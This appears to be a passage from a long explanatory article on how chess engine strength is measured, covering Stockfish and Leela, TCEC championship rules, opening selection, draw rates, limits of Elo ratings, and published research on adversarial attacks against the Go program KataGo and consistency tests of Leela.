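Stockfish's wins over Leela are no longer a test of handwritten evaluation against learned evaluation. Leela's scores may have contributed to those wins by making Stockfish stronger, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The reported 20-point gain dates from 2022, before Leela rescored all the data, and was measured between two versions of Stockfish. The gain against Leela could be smaller, since improvements tend to produce larger gains against closely related engines.

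Stockfish has adopted only part of Leela's approach. Its network scores positions but doesn't assign probabilities to moves, so the engine still chooses which moves to examine using ordering rules, reductions and pruning that its developers have refined for years. Leela uses its network both to score positions and to guide the choice of moves. Stockfish's evaluation function no longer contains handcrafted knowledge, but much of that knowledge remains in its search.

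The engines also use their computing power differently. Stockfish can examine over 500 million positions a second on the most powerful ordinary processors. Leela runs on graphics processors and examines thousands of times fewer positions, but performs billions of operations on each. Stockfish's network is still tiny compared with Leela's, although its first layer grew from 1,536 numbers wide in version 16 to 3,072 soon afterwards.

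These differences still show in play. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, in a losing position, built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break. Without any search, their network gave a draw a 76% chance. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated its advantage as winning, equivalent to seven pawns. The game was drawn. It shows that learning from Leela's evaluations had not given Stockfish all of Leela's judgement, though one game can't show how often such mistakes happen. This was before Stockfish 18, whose developers say it handles fortresses much better.

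A controlled test of the data would compare two Stockfish networks of the same design, trained for equally long on the same positions, one with scores from Leela and the other with scores from Stockfish. The Stockfish scores would have to come from a version older than June 2021, because every later version may have inherited something from Leela. Kappe asked for much the same thing in 2022, when he called the lack of a network trained purely on older Stockfish data "an opportunity missed". Both networks would then play in the current Stockfish, against each other and against the same version of Leela. Ten thousand games would be more than enough to detect a difference of 20 points between the two networks, since Stockfish's tests of that length have a margin of error of about 3 points.

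Separating the effect of the search is harder. An experimenter could run an alpha-beta search and a Monte Carlo tree search with the same network on the same processor. With Stockfish's network, the Monte Carlo search would need move probabilities from another source, and the network's design would favour alpha-beta. Leela's network would put alpha-beta at a severe disadvantage because of the delay before each score. If one kind of search won with both networks, that would be good evidence that it was better. If each won with the network built for it, that would suggest that the search and the network can't be rated separately, and that a match between Stockfish and Leela compares two complete designs.

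## What the engine championships measure

Stockfish and Leela play most of their publicised games in championships, where the organisers choose the hardware, the thinking time and the opening moves. Stockfish has dominated TCEC, the best-known championship, since 2020, but the organisers' choices have still strongly affected how many games it won, by how much, and against whom.

### How TCEC works

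Martin Thoresen founded TCEC in 2010, and the chess news site Chessdom has organised it since Season 7, according to Chessdom's *Innovations in Top Chess Engine Championship Season 28* (2025). Each season includes a knockout Cup, a Swiss tournament and an event with shuffled starting positions, but the main title is decided through a series of leagues. The best engines in each league move up and the worst move down. In the top league, the Premier Division, eight engines play one another eight times each, and the first two go on to the 100-game Superfinal. The reigning champion has to qualify like any other engine.

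TCEC gives engines more thinking time in its higher divisions. In *TCEC has no rules regarding engine uniqueness or data training*, a forum thread from 2020, Madeleine Birchfield posted the rules for Season 20. They gave each engine 30 minutes plus 5 seconds per move in the lower leagues, 90 minutes plus 10 seconds in the Premier Division, and two hours plus 10 seconds in the Superfinal. By Season 29, the Superfinal increment was 12 seconds. Lemmy user U+1F914 reported that the shortest of that match's first four games took 4 hours and 18 minutes.

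The software that runs the games ends many of them early. Under TCEC's Season 20 rules, it declares a draw from move 35 onwards if both engines have kept their evaluations within 0.15 pawns of zero for five moves without a capture or pawn move. When only six pieces are left, it looks up the result in a tablebase. It also used to award a win when both engines agreed for five moves that one side was at least ten pawns ahead, but TCEC dropped that rule in Season 20 (Guenther, 2021, forum post).

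Crashes and time forfeits count as losses. In the lowest league of Season 20, an engine called Koivisto won five of its 12 games, but it crashed in the other seven and missed promotion.

TCEC has also had to decide when two neural engines are different enough to enter separately. Its rules from around Season 14 required a neural engine to be unique in at least two of three parts: the code that trains the network, the network itself, and the program that runs it. A new network trained with Leela's code and run in Leela's program could not enter, because only the network was new. TCEC applied the rule to engines that generally needed a graphics processor (GPU), so it would not have covered the small network that Stockfish adopted in 2020.

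Birchfield complained that the Season 20 rules no longer mentioned uniqueness or training data. TCEC had issued guidance on NNUE networks, but Birchfield argued that it applied to only one Cup and wasn't binding. Winning under those rules did not show that an engine's developers had produced their own training data. This matters for Stockfish because it has been trained on Leela's data since 2021.

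### Two kinds of machine

Stockfish and most of its rivals run on ordinary processors (CPUs), while Leela runs on a separate machine with GPUs. TCEC has upgraded both machines several times.

| Period | CPU machine | GPU machine |
|---|---|---|
| Season 14 | 44 cores | one RTX 2080 Ti and one RTX 2080 |
| Season 17 | 88 cores | four RTX 2080 Ti |
| Just before Season 28 | 52 cores | two A100 |
| Since Season 28 | 256 cores | eight RTX 5090 |

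The CPU machine now has two AMD EPYC 9754 processors, which together can run 512 threads. In February 2026 Ed Schröder, the veteran engine author, asked in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* whether it was fair to match 512 threads against eight GPUs. Vincent Lejeune replied that the GPUs had 174,080 cores between them, so by Schröder's reasoning Leela had the advantage. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because a GPU core does far less than a CPU core.

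Price and electricity use are better measures, and both favour Leela. Jonathan Rosenthal, another member, put the power rating of the two processors at 720 watts and the eight cards at 4,600. Chessdom gives 3,600 watts for the cards, still five times as much as the processors. Rosenthal estimated that refurbished processors of this type cost about $5,000 and each card about $2,500, or $20,000 for all eight. Leela's machine also has two ordinary processors. The engine developer Andrew Grant could not think of any measure by which the hardware favoured Stockfish.

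This makes Stockfish's recent wins more impressive as results between complete systems. It also means Leela's second places in TCEC may overstate the strength of its software.

### The Superfinal record

The table shows every Superfinal from Season 14 to Season 29 from Stockfish's perspective. The figures for the finals Stockfish won come from the organiser, Chessdom.

| Season | Year it ended | Opponent | Stockfish's wins, draws and losses | Score |
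|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2019 | Leela | 10, 81, 9 | 50.5–49.5 |
| 15 | 2019 | Leela | 7 more losses than wins | 46.5–53.5 |
| 16 | 2019 | AllieStein | 14, 81, 5 | 54.5–45.5 |
| 17 | 2020 | Leela | 12, 71, 17 | 47.5–52.5 |
| 18 | 2020 | Leela | 23, 61, 16 | 53.5–46.5 |
| 19 | 2020 | Leela | 18, 73, 9 | 54.5–45.5 |
| 20 | 2021 | Leela | 14, 78, 8 | 53–47 |
| 21 | 2021 | Leela | 19, 74, 7 | 56–44 |
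| 22 | 2022 | KomodoDragon | 28, 63, 9 | 59.5–40.5 |
| 23 | 2022 | Leela | 27, 63, 10 | 58.5–41.5 |
| 24 | 2023 | Leela | 20, 64, 16 | 52–48 |
| 25 | 2023 | Leela | 27, 50, 23 | 52–48 |
| 26 | 2024 | Leela | 31, 52, 17 | 57–43 |
| 27 | 2025 | Leela | 35, 47, 18 | 58.5–41.5 |
| 28 | 2025 | Leela | 36, 43, 21 | 57.5–42.5 |
| 29 | 2026 | Reckless | 41, 36, 23 | 59–41 |

The score of a single Superfinal gives only a rough estimate of the gap in strength between two engines. The Leela Chess Zero project lists the result of Season 26 as a rating difference of 49 points with a margin of error of 49. Even a 57–43 win is therefore only just enough to rule out that the engines are equally strong, and the 52–48 wins in Seasons 24 and 25 could easily be due to luck.

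The whole run is much stronger evidence. If Stockfish had been only as good as its opponents, its chance of winning 12 finals in a row would have been about 1 in 4,096. Over those 1,200 games it won 319, lost 177 and scored 56%. Luck can't explain that score, though it combines results from a dozen versions of Stockfish against many versions of its rivals.

Reckless ended a run of six finals between Stockfish and Leela. Arseniy Surkov wrote it in Rust, with Peregrine and Styx as co-authors, and first applied to TCEC in August 2024. According to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*, it came 22nd in its first Swiss event and eighth in the next, then second in the Premier Division a few months later. It lost the Superfinal by 18 games. Like Stockfish, it combines alpha-beta search with an NNUE, so the Season 29 final matched two engines of the same kind,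 unlike the finals between Stockfish and Leela.

### Why TCEC chooses the openings

Games in the Superfinal start from positions that a person has selected in advance. TCEC's openings FAQ gives several reasons, including that engines tend to repeat the same openings when left to choose their own. In a 100-game test between leading engines, 88% of the games fell into just five of the standard codes for classifying openings. The organisers also want a champion that can handle many kinds of position, including ones it would never choose to play.

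The main reason is that strong engines draw too often. TCEC expects close to 90% draws between well-matched engines at long time controls if the openings are balanced. Its example is a final with 95 draws that one engine wins by three games to two. Five decisive games can't split evenly, so such a match would produce a champion even if the engines were equally strong.

TCEC therefore uses unbalanced openings, which favour one side from the start. Engines that score positions in the traditional way give White an advantage of about 0.15 to 0.20 pawns in the normal starting position. Nelson Hernandez, who picks the openings for the leagues, aims for 0.40 to 0.65 pawns in League 1 and 0.50 to 0.80 in the Premier Division. Jeroen Noomen, who has long chosen the Superfinal openings, sometimes goes above 1.00. These guidelines are not strict, and some Premier Division openings in Season 23 gave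 one side an advantage of 2 pawns, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish takes 1-point lead in TCEC Premier Division*.

For fairness, the engines play each opening twice, swapping colours for the second game. An engine wins the two games, called a game pair, if it scores more than one point out of two.

Two pairs from the Season 28 final show how this works. Both used sidelines of the French Defence, and *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) describes the games:

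- In game 93 Leela had White and won. In game 94 Stockfish had White in the same opening, and Leela held the draw. Leela won the pair by 1.5 to 0.5.
- In game 97 Leela again won with White. In game 98 Stockfish won with White too, so the pair ended 1–1.

Each engine won one game in the second pair, so Stockfish's lead didn't change. Leela's win in game 97 by itself is little evidence of its strength, because Stockfish also won when it had the better side. Commentators call an opening "busted" if the advantage is so large that either engine can win with it.

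Counting pairs also gives a more precise estimate of the gap between the engines. Stockfish's score of 57.5% in Season 28 corresponds to a lead of 52 Elo points. If all 100 games were independent, the 95% range would be about 2 to 106 points. But the games in a pair are linked, because an opening that helps Leela in one game helps Stockfish in the other. Treating the match as 50 independent pairs cancels out much of the variation caused by the openings and narrows the range to about 20 to 86 points.

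Playing each opening twice with colours reversed doesn't make every choice of opening neutral. After Season 17, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler judged that Leela was better in the French, the Benoni and the King's Indian, and Stockfish in the Open Sicilian. A set of openings with more French Defences would probably have helped Leela. According to TCEC's FAQ, networks learn mostly from the lines they rate highly and tend to neglect those they rate as inferior. Prescribed openings are meant to test that weakness, which may put engines that learn from self-play at a greater disadvantage than others.

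The amount of bias in the openings could also affect the result. In *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal*, Sadler reports that the Season 19 match was level as late as game 51. Stockfish pulled away when the openings became more unbalanced, because it was better at winning from a superior position. Leela might have lost by less, or not at all, if the whole match had used openings like the early ones.

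### Why draws became rarer

Stockfish drew 81 games in the Season 14 final and only 36 in Season 29. Engines became much stronger in those seven years, and stronger play normally leads to more draws. Faster machines and wider limits for declaring a draw should also have led to more draws. Guy Haworth reports in an account of Season 14 that the limit rose from 0.05 to 0.08 pawns that season. It had reached 0.15 by Season 20.

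More unbalanced openings explain why Stockfish went from 10 wins to 41 and the losing finalist went from 9 to 23. If Stockfish had only moved further ahead of its opponents, the losing finalist should have won less often.

The results of the Season 29 Premier Division support the same conclusion. In the thread *TCEC S29 division P started* (2026), Norm Pollock counted 91 decisive games out of 224, including two decided by crashes. White won all 91. If engines had been making more mistakes in level positions, Black would have won some of those games.

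Season 29 had 45 more decisive games than Season 14, and by a rough calculation, 28 of them came from the two engines trading wins. In Season 14, each finalist won at least 9 games, so 18 of the 19 decisive games cancelled out. In Season 29, each won at least 23, so 46 of the 64 cancelled out. The other 17 extra decisive games came from Stockfish's larger lead, which the openings also made possible. If the finalists had drawn 90 of their 100 games, Stockfish could have finished at most 10 wins ahead, but it finished 18 ahead.

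The openings therefore account for nearly all of the fall in draws. The exact share is uncertain because the opponents also changed. A match between the Season 29 finalists using the Season 14 openings would determine that share.

Draws have fallen unevenly, which also suggests that they depend on the choice of openings. They dropped from 71 in Season 17 to 61 in Season 18, when the openings were "somewhat sharper", according to Sadler in *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*. They rose to 78 in Season 20. TCEC's stated target for the Superfinal was 65% to 80% draws, but every final since Season 22 has had fewer than 65%.

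More decisive games did not produce many more decisive pairs. An African Chess Confederation report on the Season 23 final mentions 21 decisive pairs, two of which Leela won. The Season 28 summary describes five pair wins for Leela and one pair in which Stockfish won both games. These counts and the final scores are enough to work out what happened in all 50 pairs of each match.

| Result of the pair | Season 23 | Season 28 |
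|---|---|---|
| Stockfish won | 19 | 19 |
| Leela won | 2 | 5 |
| Tied, one win each | 8 | 16 |
| Tied, two draws | 21 | 10 |

Season 28 had 20 fewer draws than Season 23, with 57 decisive games instead of 37, but only three more pairs had a winner. The main change was that many openings went from too safe to too one-sided, and both kinds produce tied pairs. Without the extra bias, the stronger engines of 2025 would probably have tied some of the pairs that had a winner. But the roughly 50% increase in decisive games did not provide 50% more information about which engine was better.

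### Two leads of 52 points

AlphaZero's second match against Stockfish and Stockfish's Season 28 win over Leela had very different results, but both correspond to the same rating gap of about 52 Elo points.

| | AlphaZero against Stockfish 8 | Stockfish against Leela, Season 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 1,000 | 100 |
| Winner's wins, draws and losses | 155, 839, 6 | 36, 43, 21 |
| Share of draws | 84% | 43% |
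| Winner's lead in wins per 100 games | 14.9 | 15 |
| Winner's share of decisive games | 96% | 63% |
| Elo lead | 52 | 52 |

Elo depends only on the average score, so AlphaZero's lead of 14.9 wins per 100 games and Stockfish's lead of 15 count as nearly identical, even though AlphaZero hardly ever lost and Stockfish lost more than a fifth of its games.

AlphaZero played from the normal starting position, where a weaker engine can often draw but rarely gets a chance to win. Its lead was already close to the maximum possible with so many draws, so a much stronger engine that drew just as often would have received almost the same rating.

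Leela's 21 wins came from openings that often gave it a large advantage. Stockfish won the same opening with colours reversed in 16 cases, so Leela won only five pairs of games, while Stockfish won 19. That result is still less one-sided than AlphaZero's 155 wins to 6, but it is much closer to it than the count of individual wins, 36 to 21.

The 43% draw rate in Season 28 allowed a much larger rating lead. An engine that won every decisive game would have led by about 225 Elo points. The practical limit was lower because some of the openings were nearly lost for whichever engine had the worse side.

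Different openings could have changed Stockfish's rating lead even with the same two engines. In the 34 pairs where the engines did not each win one game, Stockfish scored 41.5 points out of 68, or 61%, which is a lead of 78 Elo. If Noomen had replaced the other 16 openings with ones that separated the engines as well as these 34 did, Stockfish would have scored about 61% over the whole match. If all the openings had been balanced and 90% of the games drawn, its lead could not have been more than 35 Elo.

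The two 52-point leads therefore don't show that Stockfish was as far ahead of Leela in 2025 as AlphaZero was ahead of Stockfish in 2018. Each lead predicts how the same engines would score in more games of the same kind. AlphaZero's lead is also a much more precise estimate, because its match was ten times as long.

### How the format changes the ranking

In TCEC's Swiss tournaments, engines play a different opponent in each round, and many of those opponents are much weaker than the favourites. Leela won Swiss 6 and, in 2024, Swiss 7. Stockfish beat Leela in the Superfinals just before and just after Swiss 7.

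Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7* gives the scores as 15.5 out of 22 for Leela and 14.5 for Stockfish. Each round was a two-game match. Leela won nine of its 11 matches and tied the other two, against Stockfish and Ceres, so all nine wins were by 1.5 to 0.5. Stockfish dropped points to lower-rated engines. One point is only the difference between tying two matches and winning them 1.5 to 0.5, so the result doesn't prove that Leela was better even at this format. But it does show that the best engine in a long match can finish second in a tournament where beating weaker opponents matters most.

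In the leagues, an engine can also go unbeaten without finishing first. In Season 17, Stockfish had 7 wins, 29 draws and no losses in the Premier Division but finished half a point behind Leela, which won ten games and lost two. Both reached the final. Leela was undefeated in Season 16 but came third and missed the final. Stockfish was also unbeaten in Season 10 but missed the final, which Houdini and Komodo played.

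Leela may have been the stronger challenger in Season 29 too. It scored 50% against Stockfish in the Premier Division, as Jouni Uski noted in *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), while Reckless lost to Stockfish 3.5 to 4.5 over eight games. Reckless qualified because it took more points from the rest of the field, finishing with 34 to Leela's 31. Uri Blass replied in the same thread that the Premier Division had too few games to count for much and compared the finals, where Leela had scored 42.5 against Stockfish in Season 28 and Reckless scored 41 in Season 29. Those results are too close to show which was better, especially since both Stockfish and the openings had changed.

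A place in the final can depend on a single game. Leela qualified for the Season 28 Superfinal by beating Integral, a newcomer and its rival for second place, in the last game of the Premier Division, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish wins TCEC Premier Division, the Superfinal starts on Sunday*.

Luck matters more in the Cup. Under the 2020 rules, a match lasted four games, and tied engines played extra pairs of games until one of them won a pair. Chessdom warned in *Stockfish wins the jubilee edition of the TCEC Cup* that such short matches make an upset more likely. In the Season 28 final, Stockfish won 19 of the 24 pairs that had a winner. At that rate, Leela would beat Stockfish about one time in five in a tiebreak decided by the first such pair.

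Stockfish won every Cup from the seventh to the sixteenth except the eleventh. It won two of the finals by a single game, with 10 wins to Leela's 9 in Cup 12 and 12 wins to 11 in Cup 14.

In the Rapid event of Chess.com's CCC, each engine gets ten minutes plus three seconds per move, less than a tenth of the basic time in a TCEC final. Andrew Grant wrote in the hardware thread that CCC has used the same machines for years, with two 64-core processors for most engines and two A100 graphics cards for Leela. That makes changes in its rankings a better guide to software progress. On those machines, Leela has fallen from first place to fifth in Rapid and even lower in the faster events.

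Leela does better at TCEC, where it gets more thinking time and stronger hardware. In *Lzero is number 5. engine?*, Uski estimated that Leela searches ten times faster at TCEC, while going from 128 to 256 CPU cores gains only 1 or 2 Elo points. If these estimates are roughly right, the hardware explains a good part of the difference. But we can't separate its effect from that of thinking time by comparing the two championships, because they differ in both.

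CCRL's lists are based on far more games, but their order at the top can still depend on the type of chess. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (13th December)* (2025) ranked Chess.com's engine Torch first for shuffled starting positions with 4090, ahead of Stockfish 17.1 with 4081 and Reckless with 4077. The engines had the equivalent of two minutes for 40 moves. The margins of error were 10 to 13 points, so any of the three could have been the strongest. Stockfish was the champion of TCEC's events for shuffled positions at the time.

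Stockfish also does well in simpler tests. Agron Kovaci replayed the Season 29 openings as blitz games on one thread and posted the standings in *Stockfish vs Reckless (TCEC Season 29 Replay)*. After 276 games each, Stockfish 18 had scored 65.6%, Stockfish 17.1 61.7% and the best version of Reckless 55.4%. These partial standings come from one hobbyist's computer, but they suggest that Stockfish's win in Season 29 did not depend on TCEC's 256 cores.

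### What a title certifies

A TCEC title belongs to one build of an engine. Stockfish usually enters a development version instead of an official release, and the rules have let both finalists update between the Premier Division and the Superfinal. Sadler wrote that Stockfish's developers produced updates "at a furious pace" before the Season 18 final. The build that wins the title may therefore differ slightly from the one that qualified.

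Winning the title also depends on reliability. In game 43 of the Season 28 final, Leela ran out of time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug. If the game had been drawn, Stockfish would have won by 57 to 43 instead of 57.5 to 42.5. The forfeit didn't change who won the match, but in Season 14, when the final margin was one game, a single time forfeit could have decided the title.

Stockfish's 12 consecutive titles show that it has been the best engine in long matches from varied, unbalanced openings on TCEC's hardware. Its CCC titles support the same conclusion for fast games. Neither record shows that Stockfish's search or network is better than Leela's, because the engines differ in both.

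The titles are also a poor measure of progress. Stockfish won by 53.5 to 46.5 in Season 18 and by 59 to 41 in Season 29, but between those seasons the openings, the machines and Stockfish's opponent all changed. The larger margin could mean that Stockfish had improved faster than its rivals, or that the new openings made the same advantage easier to see. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* says that each season's Stockfish is noticeably stronger than the last. That may well be true, but a Superfinal can't confirm it because the previous season's version doesn't play in it.

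## What a rating does not show about an engine

Unlike a Superfinal, a rating list can keep last year's Stockfish in the pool and test it against the same opponents as this year's. But a rating averages the results of thousands of games, which can hide a lot, including positions that an amateur would handle better than the engine.

### Ratings depend on the opponents

Elo ratings can be compared only within one pool of players, so an engine that CCRL rates at 2800 isn't necessarily as strong as a person with a FIDE rating of 2800.

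Two pools of players can be linked if enough people compete in both. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, compared ratings on Lichess with those of FIDE and the US federation and found close to straight-line relationships, so a rating in one of these pools gives a fair idea of a rating in another. Top eng ​ine ratings have no such link to human ratings, because leading players and leading engines hardly ever play each other in rated games. CCRL's rating for Stockfish is about 770 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak FIDE rating. If the two ratings were on one scale, Stockfish would be expected to score 98.8% against Carlsen, leaving him two or three draws in a hundred games, but only a long match could test that prediction.

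Researchers sometimes place an engine on the human rating scale by comparing it with a second engine. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) used Stockfish 13, which someone else had already placed on that scale, to rate a small version of Leela at about 3050. Leela had scored about 59%, give or take 3 percentage points, against Stockfish with both engines limited to a fixed amount of search. That result only narrows Leela's lead to between 42 and 85 points, and any error in Stockfish's human-scale rating carries over in full to Leela's.

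That error could be large. DeepMind's network without search was rated about 600 points higher against people on Lichess than against programs on the same site. These problems matter when someone compares an engine with a person or compares ratings from different lists, but they matter little for ranking engines within one list.

### When players beat one another in a circle

Suppose engine A scores 80% against B, B scores 80% against C, and C scores 80% against A. Each engine averages 50%, so all three get the same rating. Elo then predicts an even score for every pairing, which is wrong by 30 percentage points each time. No other ratings would fix this, because A would have to be rated above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible.

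Suppose the pool gains a near-copy of C, which gets the same results as C against A and B and scores 50% against C itself. If all the engines play each other equally often, B now averages 60%, C and its copy 50%, and A 40%. The best-fitting ratings put B 106 points above A and predict that B will score 65% against A, but it actually scores 20%. B has gained because the pool now contains two opponents that it beats, even though no engine has become stronger or weaker. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns about this effect of near-copies, which could occur in engine tournaments that include several versions of one program.

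*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that, in some simple games, Elo can also misrank players who don't beat each other in a circle. If A scores 51% against both B and C, while B scores 99% against C, then A beats both opponents. But B has the higher average score and so the higher rating. A mild case of this occurred in TCEC's Season 16, when Leela came third in the top league without losing a game.

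*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proved that games like chess and Go contain enormous circles of players, in which each player beats the next and the last beats the first. In Go, these circles can have at least 2^1000 members. The players in the proof use their early moves to signal who they are, then look up in a prearranged table which of them should lose on purpose. Nobody plays like this, so the proof is little evidence of how common circles are among real opponents.

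Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that real games are shaped like a spinning top. The shape is widest at middling strength, where players have many styles that counter one another. It narrows towards the strongest players, where skill matters more than style, and towards players who are trying to lose. For most of the games, they built about 1,000 programs by varying how far each one searched and how it randomly broke ties. All nine real games they tested had this shape, but the games they name, such as Connect Four and StarCraft II, don't include chess.

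Sanjaya and colleagues looked for the same shape in human chess, using a collection of more than a billion online games. They sorted players into rating bands, calculated each band's average score against every other band, and counted the circles of three. Circles were most common between ratings of about 1300 and 1700 and rarer above and below that range. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern among human players of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

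This is weaker evidence about engines than it looks. A rating band averages over many people, so it mostly hides the individual styles that should cause circles. Even a tiny average advantage counts as a win. Where two bands had no games against each other, the researchers used Elo's prediction instead. Elo's predictions can't form a circle among themselves, so circles may look rarer than they are at ratings where games are scarce.

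A better reason to expect few circles among the best engines is that a perfect player couldn't belong to one, because it would never lose a two-game match with colours reversed. Players close to perfect have less room for circles. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) found that advanced ways of choosing AlphaZero's training opponents, designed for games with many circles, gained little over simpler ones. They suggest that chess may have few circles, though other explanations are possible.

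An easy direct test would be for Stockfish, Leela and Reckless to play 1,000 games per pairing from the same openings. AlphaZero's 1,000-game match had a margin of error of about 8 Elo points, so this test would clearly reveal a circle in which each engine led the next by 20 points.

### The Go program that amateurs can beat

In Go, researchers found a circle of players, each able to beat the next, that includes a superhuman program. They found it by looking for an opponent that could beat that particular program, not for a generally strong player.

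In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns from self-play much as AlphaZero did. They trained an opponent, called an adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

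Researchers trained an adversary that won 99.9% of its games against the Go engine KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points, which ended the game. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second adversary, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. Against this adversary, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

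The second adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human player. Based on those games alone, the adversary's Elo rating would be more than 600 points above KataGo's. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs, who lose to the professionals that KataGo beats.

People can also use the adversary's strategy. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone.

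KataGo's developer then started a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and a stronger defence of their own, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The table shows how often an adversary trained against each version won.

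| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on the attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, trained on it for longer | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on newer attacks too | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat, but each version still lost to attacks that look almost the same to a person as the ones it had learned to handle. Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, and it had the same weakness. They suspect the cause is self-play, which Leela also uses, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its blind spots.

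### Looking for similar weaknesses in chess

The closest comparable test in chess looked for contradictions in an engine's evaluations instead of training an opponent to beat it. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) gave Leela pairs of positions that should have the same value. For example, if a player has only one legal move, the evaluation shouldn't change after that move. If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating the board shouldn't change it either. When Leela rates the two positions very differently, at least one rating must be wrong, even if we can't tell which.

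Leela evaluated each position on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1, searching 400 positions each time. Rotating or reflecting the board changed the evaluation by more than 0.5, or a quarter of a point in expected score, in 0.09% of 200,000 random positions without pawns. In positions with a forced move from a database of real games, playing that move changed the evaluation by that much in 0.01% of cases. In one position from a master game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move that let White force checkmate.

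Eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of three to seven. An evolutionary search for bad positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. So Leela has rare, severe errors, and someone who looks for them can find more. The Go attack was so damaging because an opponent could steer a whole game into a position where the program failed. Fluri and colleagues did not show that an opponent could do this to Leela.

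An attack like the one that beat KataGo may be impossible in chess. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable, and Zahavy and colleagues note that chess players have tried to fool computers for decades with less and less success. In 2008 Hikaru Nakamura could still beat Rybka, then the top engine, by blocking the position and getting it to play too aggressively for a win. This decline is only moderately reassuring, because Go players had used KataGo for about three years without finding the ring attack. A program trained to beat KataGo found it, and the same approach would be worth trying against Leela and Stockfish.

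### Mistakes in positions with known answers

Tablebases allow a more exact test. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, took nine types of three- and four-piece ending and had Leela choose a move in every position where a wrong move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only delayed a win.

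With a strong network and 400 simulations per move, Leela made no mistakes in endings with three pieces. In endings with four pieces, it made 714 mistakes in about 20.6 million positions, or one in 29,000. Without search, the same network made 47,581 mistakes. An early network, rated about 1,350 points lower in self-play, made about 172,000 mistakes even with 400 simulations. In these endings, a much higher rating did come with far fewer mistakes.

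The remaining errors could take a lot of search to correct. In one position two king moves won, but Leela chose a third that only drew, and it didn't switch until it had run about 12,000 simulations.

These mistakes rarely affect championship games, because engines can look up the answers in endgame tablebases. But these lookups have also caused mistakes. Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018) describes an early version of the engine that could consult tablebases only right after a capture or pawn move. With seven pieces on the board and a 99% chance of winning, it might give a piece away because the tablebase listed the resulting six-piece position as a certain win. It then had to find the win by itself and sometimes failed.

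*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) reports a similar test of both engines, with up to five pieces and mostly without search. Stockfish 15.1 made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. Leela also did better in four selected endings when each engine could search 400 positions. These results don't show that Leela is the better endgame player, because the researchers had set both engines to a rating of 2850, far below full strength, and Stockfish's network was never meant to choose moves without search. Stockfish can also examine 400 positions in under a thousandth of a second on one processor core, so the 400-position limit gave the two engines very different amounts of time.

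Some of Leela's errors come from the way it searches. *Impartial Games* (2022) reports that Leela struggles with zugzwang and waiting moves, and that it missed a forced checkmate in five moves in a position from a game with Stockfish 12. An alpha-beta engine would normally find such a mate almost at once. In a puzzle discussed in *Chess AI* (2021), Leela examined 60 million positions without finding a forced mate. It spent 92.5% of them on a tempting capture and only 7.4% on the knight check, which its policy had rated less likely. It could not recognize the check's value until its search reached the checkmate.

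The lower-rated of two engines can even do better on puzzles. Zahavy and colleagues retrained AlphaZero until it matched the original's results against Stockfish 8. They then gave it 100 million simulations per puzzle and Stockfish 20 minutes on 16 threads.

| Puzzle set | Puzzles | AlphaZero | Stockfish 8 | Stockfish 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Test Suite | 1,088 | 97.0% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
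| Lichess | 560 | 93.7% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Hard Talkchess | about 200 | 66.0% | 73.9% | 87.6% |
| Penrose | 53 | 45.3% | 32.2% | 56.6% |
| Challenge | 15 | 30.0% | 46.7% | 51.3% |

AlphaZero was the stronger player but did worse than Stockfish 8 on every set of test positions except Penrose, which tests whether an engine evaluates blocked positions and fortresses correctly. The comparison is somewhat biased because Stockfish had checked the solutions to the first two sets. The last two sets are small, and people chose their positions because they confuse computers. These positions can reveal an engine's errors but don't measure how often it makes them in games.

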